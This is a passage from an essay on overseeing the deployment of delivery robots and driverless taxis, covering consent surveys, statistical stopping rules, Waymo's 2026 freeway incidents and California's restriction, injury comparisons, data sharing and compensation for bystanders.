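The company reports each answer to the first question separately. It publishes the following table before the survey begins, so that it can't decide afterwards that a bad result was good enough.

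| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone points out a way the robot could seriously injure a person, and a test confirms it | No launch until the company has fixed the fault and repeated the test |
| A wheelchair user can't get past a robot on one of the pavements | The robots stay off that pavement |
| More than 20 percent of any group object because of safety | The company changes the plan and asks that group again |
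| More than half of the residents surveyed object | The company cancels the launch |
| The company has not reached one of the groups | The launch waits until it has |
| Couriers expect to lose work | The company publishes an estimate of the losses, and the city council decides what the couriers are owed |

The figures of 20 percent and one half are judgements, and another neighbourhood might reasonably choose lower ones. A panel from outside the company should decide whether a result has met the conditions. Its members should include a wheelchair user and a parent from the school, both with full votes, as the patients on the RSI trial's committee had.

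Suppose that 210 of the 400 residents approve, 150 don't mind, 32 object and 8 don't know. The company could truthfully advertise that 90 percent approve or don't mind. But having 32 objectors among 400 residents suggests that about 480 adults in the neighbourhood object, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 320 to 640.

Eighteen of the 32 objectors mention the same narrow pavement beside the school. The company takes that pavement off the robots' routes and asks the 32 again. Eleven still object, some because of the cameras and others because they don't want robots on pavements at all. The company's published conditions allow it to launch. The company offers to delete recordings of anyone who asks, and within a month it sends every household a list of the objections, the changes it made and its reasons for rejecting the remaining objections.

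## Checking results after launch and stopping when needed

The delivery robots in the last example start work even though some people are known to object and thousands of neighbours were never asked. Since these people never gave permission, they can't withdraw it. They can reasonably expect to see how often the robots hurt people like them, to get an answer when they complain, and to be told if a robot has endangered them. They are also owed compensation for any injury, and someone outside the company should be able to stop the robots.

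### How a trial decides to stop

Emergency trials also act on people who never agreed, and the US exception from informed consent requires an independent committee to monitor the trial's data. The committee usually consists of doctors and at least one statistician, none of whom works for the sponsor or enrols patients. Before the trial starts, the committee's charter sets how often it will meet, which results it will examine, and how bad they must be for it to recommend stopping. A separate statistician then sends the committee the numbers of deaths and serious complications in each treatment group. The doctors running the trial normally don't see these figures, because a doctor who thought one treatment was working better might become more selective about whom she enrols.

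Fixing the rule in advance matters because early results fluctuate. If two treatments are equally good and a committee compares them five times, stopping whenever the difference passes the usual 5 percent test, it will find a difference that isn't there about 14 percent of the time. The *O'Brien–Fleming rule* keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent by requiring much stronger evidence early on. With three evenly spaced meetings, the committee stops only if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 0.05 percent of the time at the first meeting, 1.4 percent at the second and 4.5 percent at the third. Many committees require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because more patients would die of the treatment while the committee waited for near certainty.

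Unlike a clinical trial, a fleet of taxis or robots usually has no control group, so the committee needs a baseline. The fleet also has no set end point, and its software keeps changing, so miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the current version. A trial committee normally only advises the sponsor, but a fleet committee should be able to impose a temporary restriction itself, with a public regulator deciding whether to extend it.

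### A stopping rule for cyclists

Suppose human drivers in some city would injure four cyclists in every 10 million miles, and a committee reviews a taxi fleet each time it has driven that far. (These numbers are invented.) The committee has to choose how many injured cyclists will make it act.

| The committee acts at | If the taxis match human drivers, it acts | If they are twice as dangerous, it acts |
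|---|---|---|
| 6 injuries | 21% of the time | 81% of the time |
| 9 injuries | 2% of the time | 41% of the time |

The company will prefer a threshold of nine because a needless pause costs it money, while a cyclist will prefer six because at nine the committee would miss a doubling of her risk more often than it would catch it. A sensible charter could use both thresholds. At six, the taxis would slow down around cyclists while engineers examine every crash. At nine, they would stop carrying passengers until the company has found the fault and tested a repair. Over 12 reviews, a fleet that is no worse than human drivers would have about a 23 percent chance of at least one unnecessary stop, which seems tolerable when passengers can take another taxi.

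Each group needs its own threshold, because a committee that watched only the total would never have acted on the extra pedestrian injuries in the earlier example.

Stopping a home robot takes more care. If the grandmother relies on it to get out of her chair, switching it off remotely could leave her there all day. The operator should therefore arrange a backup carer in advance, and the robot should finish any lift it has begun before shutting down.

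### What a clean record proves

A new fleet may have no serious injuries at all, which is good news but proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is r injuries per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an injury, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is roughly

3 ÷ n

Thirty million clean miles rule out a rate above one in 10 million. But if the cars drove only 3 million of those miles near cyclists, the bound on the rate of injuring a cyclist is one in a million, ten times weaker. If they drove 30,000 miles past roadworks, the bound for road workers is one in 10,000. With the same mix of driving, lowering the cyclists' bound to one in 10 million would take 300 million miles in total, and lowering the road workers' bound to that level would take 30 billion.

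The cars may be safe around road workers, but nobody knows yet, and the workers bear that uncertainty from the first day. A company can find out sooner by testing with cones and dummies on a closed track, and it can keep the cars slow near roadworks until they have built up a record there. It shouldn't use the bound for all traffic in place of evidence about road workers.

The same arithmetic applies to the tea-carrying robot, which was supposed to scald the toddler no more than once in 20,000 cups if the cup had a lid. Confirming that takes 60,000 cups without a scald, in homes with a small child. At four cups a day, one family would need 41 years, while 1,000 such families would need about two weeks. No household can check its own robot, so somebody has to pool the results from many homes.

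### Three cars in a closed lane

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280 the next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

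On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after finding that their freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It did so by restricting both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, though its cars still use ordinary streets (company statement in Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026).

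Waymo says the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so a stopping rule that counted only injuries would have let the cars continue until one hit somebody. To protect a small group in great danger, a committee has to count the events that come before an injury, such as a car driving between cones towards people on foot.

Waymo already had its own Field Safety Committee. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's filing with the federal regulator, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or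 both. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, and on 25 June it began returning cars to freeways.

The in-house committee stopped the cars quickly both times but was weaker at deciding when they could go back. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo's November recall notice lists at least eight more such entries between 1 October and 6 November. He also dates the entry by three cars to a few days after a further update on 6 November, whereas the DMV dates it to the day before. If Wilkins is right, the cars drove into the closure despite an update meant to reduce that danger.

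School buses raise a similar worry. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars had stopped for school buses and then set off again while the red lights were still flashing, and it recalled the software. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the known violations came after the repair, so the regulator has opened an inquiry into whether it worked. In both cases, the people at risk had to rely on the company's judgement that it had fixed the problem.

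### The terms for return

Under the freeway restriction, the DMV makes that judgement. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", a DMV spokesman said in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The department has given no date for a decision. On 20 November, Waymo said it was still working on the remedy. Its new recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

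These terms are sensible but vague, because nobody has published how reliable the cars must be. The department could use the 3/n rule to set a figure. To be 95 percent sure that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it meets, the department would need to see 3,000 closures without an entry. That may still be too lenient, since a fleet that met 100 closures a day could enter one every ten days. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without sending an empty car towards a road crew. If the person behind the wheel had to intervene at a closure, the department should count it as an entry.

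California has gone further before, when Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. The department ordinarily grants a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026). If each permit stated the conditions for losing it, road workers would know what protection they have, and companies would find it harder to call a restriction arbitrary.

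### Injuries by type of road user

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that is good evidence against the view that its cars are dangerous in general. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes that injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction at the 95% bound |
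|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 80% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 86% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 76% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 66% |

The last column replaces Waymo's count with the highest rate reasonably compatible with it, and treats the human figures as exact. The evidence is weaker for smaller groups, but all three are clearly better off than the human average. Waymo also had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

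Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that the federal regulator requires. Its figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas. It counts only passenger vehicles and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. When comparing injuries of all severities, it assumes that 32 percent of human crashes are not reported to police. It does not apply this correction to serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The company publishes the identifiers of the crash reports so that others can repeat the analysis.

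Comparing Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk ones in old cars, is fairly lenient, but that can't explain much of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance study that also compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90 percent lower than those for the newest cars and 92 percent lower than those for human drivers overall.

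A more important limit is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If one of its cars frightens a cyclist into the path of a van, the comparison omits her injury. Such injuries may be rare, but a car can cause them by its position in the lane. The table still has no row for children, wheelchair users or road workers.

The human figures leave out freeways, so the comparison can't be used to answer the DMV's question, however many miles it covers. Waymo's cars seem much safer than human drivers for someone crossing a city street, but they also kept driving into places where road crews work.

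The injury figures are a reason not to stop the whole fleet. If human drivers covered the same miles on city streets, they would cause about one more serious injury for every 5 million miles than Waymo's cars do. Banning the cars only from freeways would avoid most of those extra injuries. The ban would send the cars on longer routes through streets with more pedestrians, but at Waymo's recorded rate they would injure about one more pedestrian for every 39 million extra miles. Moving that much risk from road crews to pedestrians seems easy to justify.

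### Who gets the data

Waymo publishes its comparison voluntarily, and another company could choose to publish nothing. US operators must report their crashes, but a crash count without mileage is a poor measure of danger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files these reports, but without mileage data it can compare only the mix of crash types. If pedestrian crashes make up a tenth of one company's total and a fifth of another's, the second company may have more pedestrian crashes per mile or just fewer crashes of other kinds.

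The freeway incidents show the same gap. The cars entered construction zones 13 times in April and May, and at least eight times in October and early November. Judging whether the June update helped requires knowing how many closures the cars met in each period, and those figures aren't public.

The data sharing that *Mutual Benefit* proposes could give the public something in return for its part in road tests, but safety is a better reason to make sharing compulsory. A road closure that confused one company's cars could confuse another's, and road crews shouldn't be put in danger again because the second company wasn't told about the problem.

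Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason for companies to keep their software private, but a weaker reason to withhold detailed records. A description of where the cones stood and what the car did reveals little about how the software works. Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing video, since the people in it never agreed to appear, but an independent committee can watch the video without publishing it.

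They can also say that people will misread the figures, and Waymo has some evidence for this. Human drivers fail to report about 60 percent of crashes that damage only property, while driverless car companies must report even tiny ones. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. A newspaper that compared raw totals would make the company look far worse than it is. But the remedy is to publish more data, including mileage and crash severity.

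A reasonable rule would require every company to publish quarterly figures on the miles its vehicles drive, the injuries that occur and the times its vehicles enter closed areas, broken down by group and type of road. The committee would also receive the video and the complaints. Competing companies would receive a description of each dangerous scene within a few weeks, with faces and number plates removed.

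### Complaints, notice and compensation

If a taxi passes a cyclist too closely, the incident won't appear in a crash report. The cyclist needs a phone number on the car that reaches a person, a reply within a fixed time, and a copy of her complaint sent automatically to the committee. Ten complaints about one junction may reveal a fault months before anyone gets hurt there. People who are busy, don't speak the language or expect nothing to change are less likely to complain, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The committee should also ask road crews, police and school crossing staff what they have seen.

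Telling people about an incident is easier than asking for their consent beforehand. Nobody could have found everyone on Route 101 in advance, but a contractor knows who worked the night shift. Each of those workers should hear what happened, why, and what will change. California was too slow to notify the public. Its restriction took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November. Road crews in Phoenix, Miami and Austin had an interest in knowing sooner, because Waymo's cars used freeways there too.

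An injured bystander should not have to prove that the software was at fault, since the company holds nearly all the evidence. Paying without proof of fault would be cheap for a company with Waymo's record. The table shows 24 crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists in 271.3 million miles. If each injured one person, and the average payment were $250,000 (an invented figure), the cost would be about 2 cents a mile, or 11 cents on a five-mile trip. A company with a more dangerous fleet would pay more, which gives it a reason to make the fleet safer.

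But paying compensation must not entitle a company to continue. A company might find it cheaper to compensate a few injured road workers each year than to keep its cars off the freeway at night. The committee should therefore count an injury towards its stopping rule whether or not the company has paid for it.
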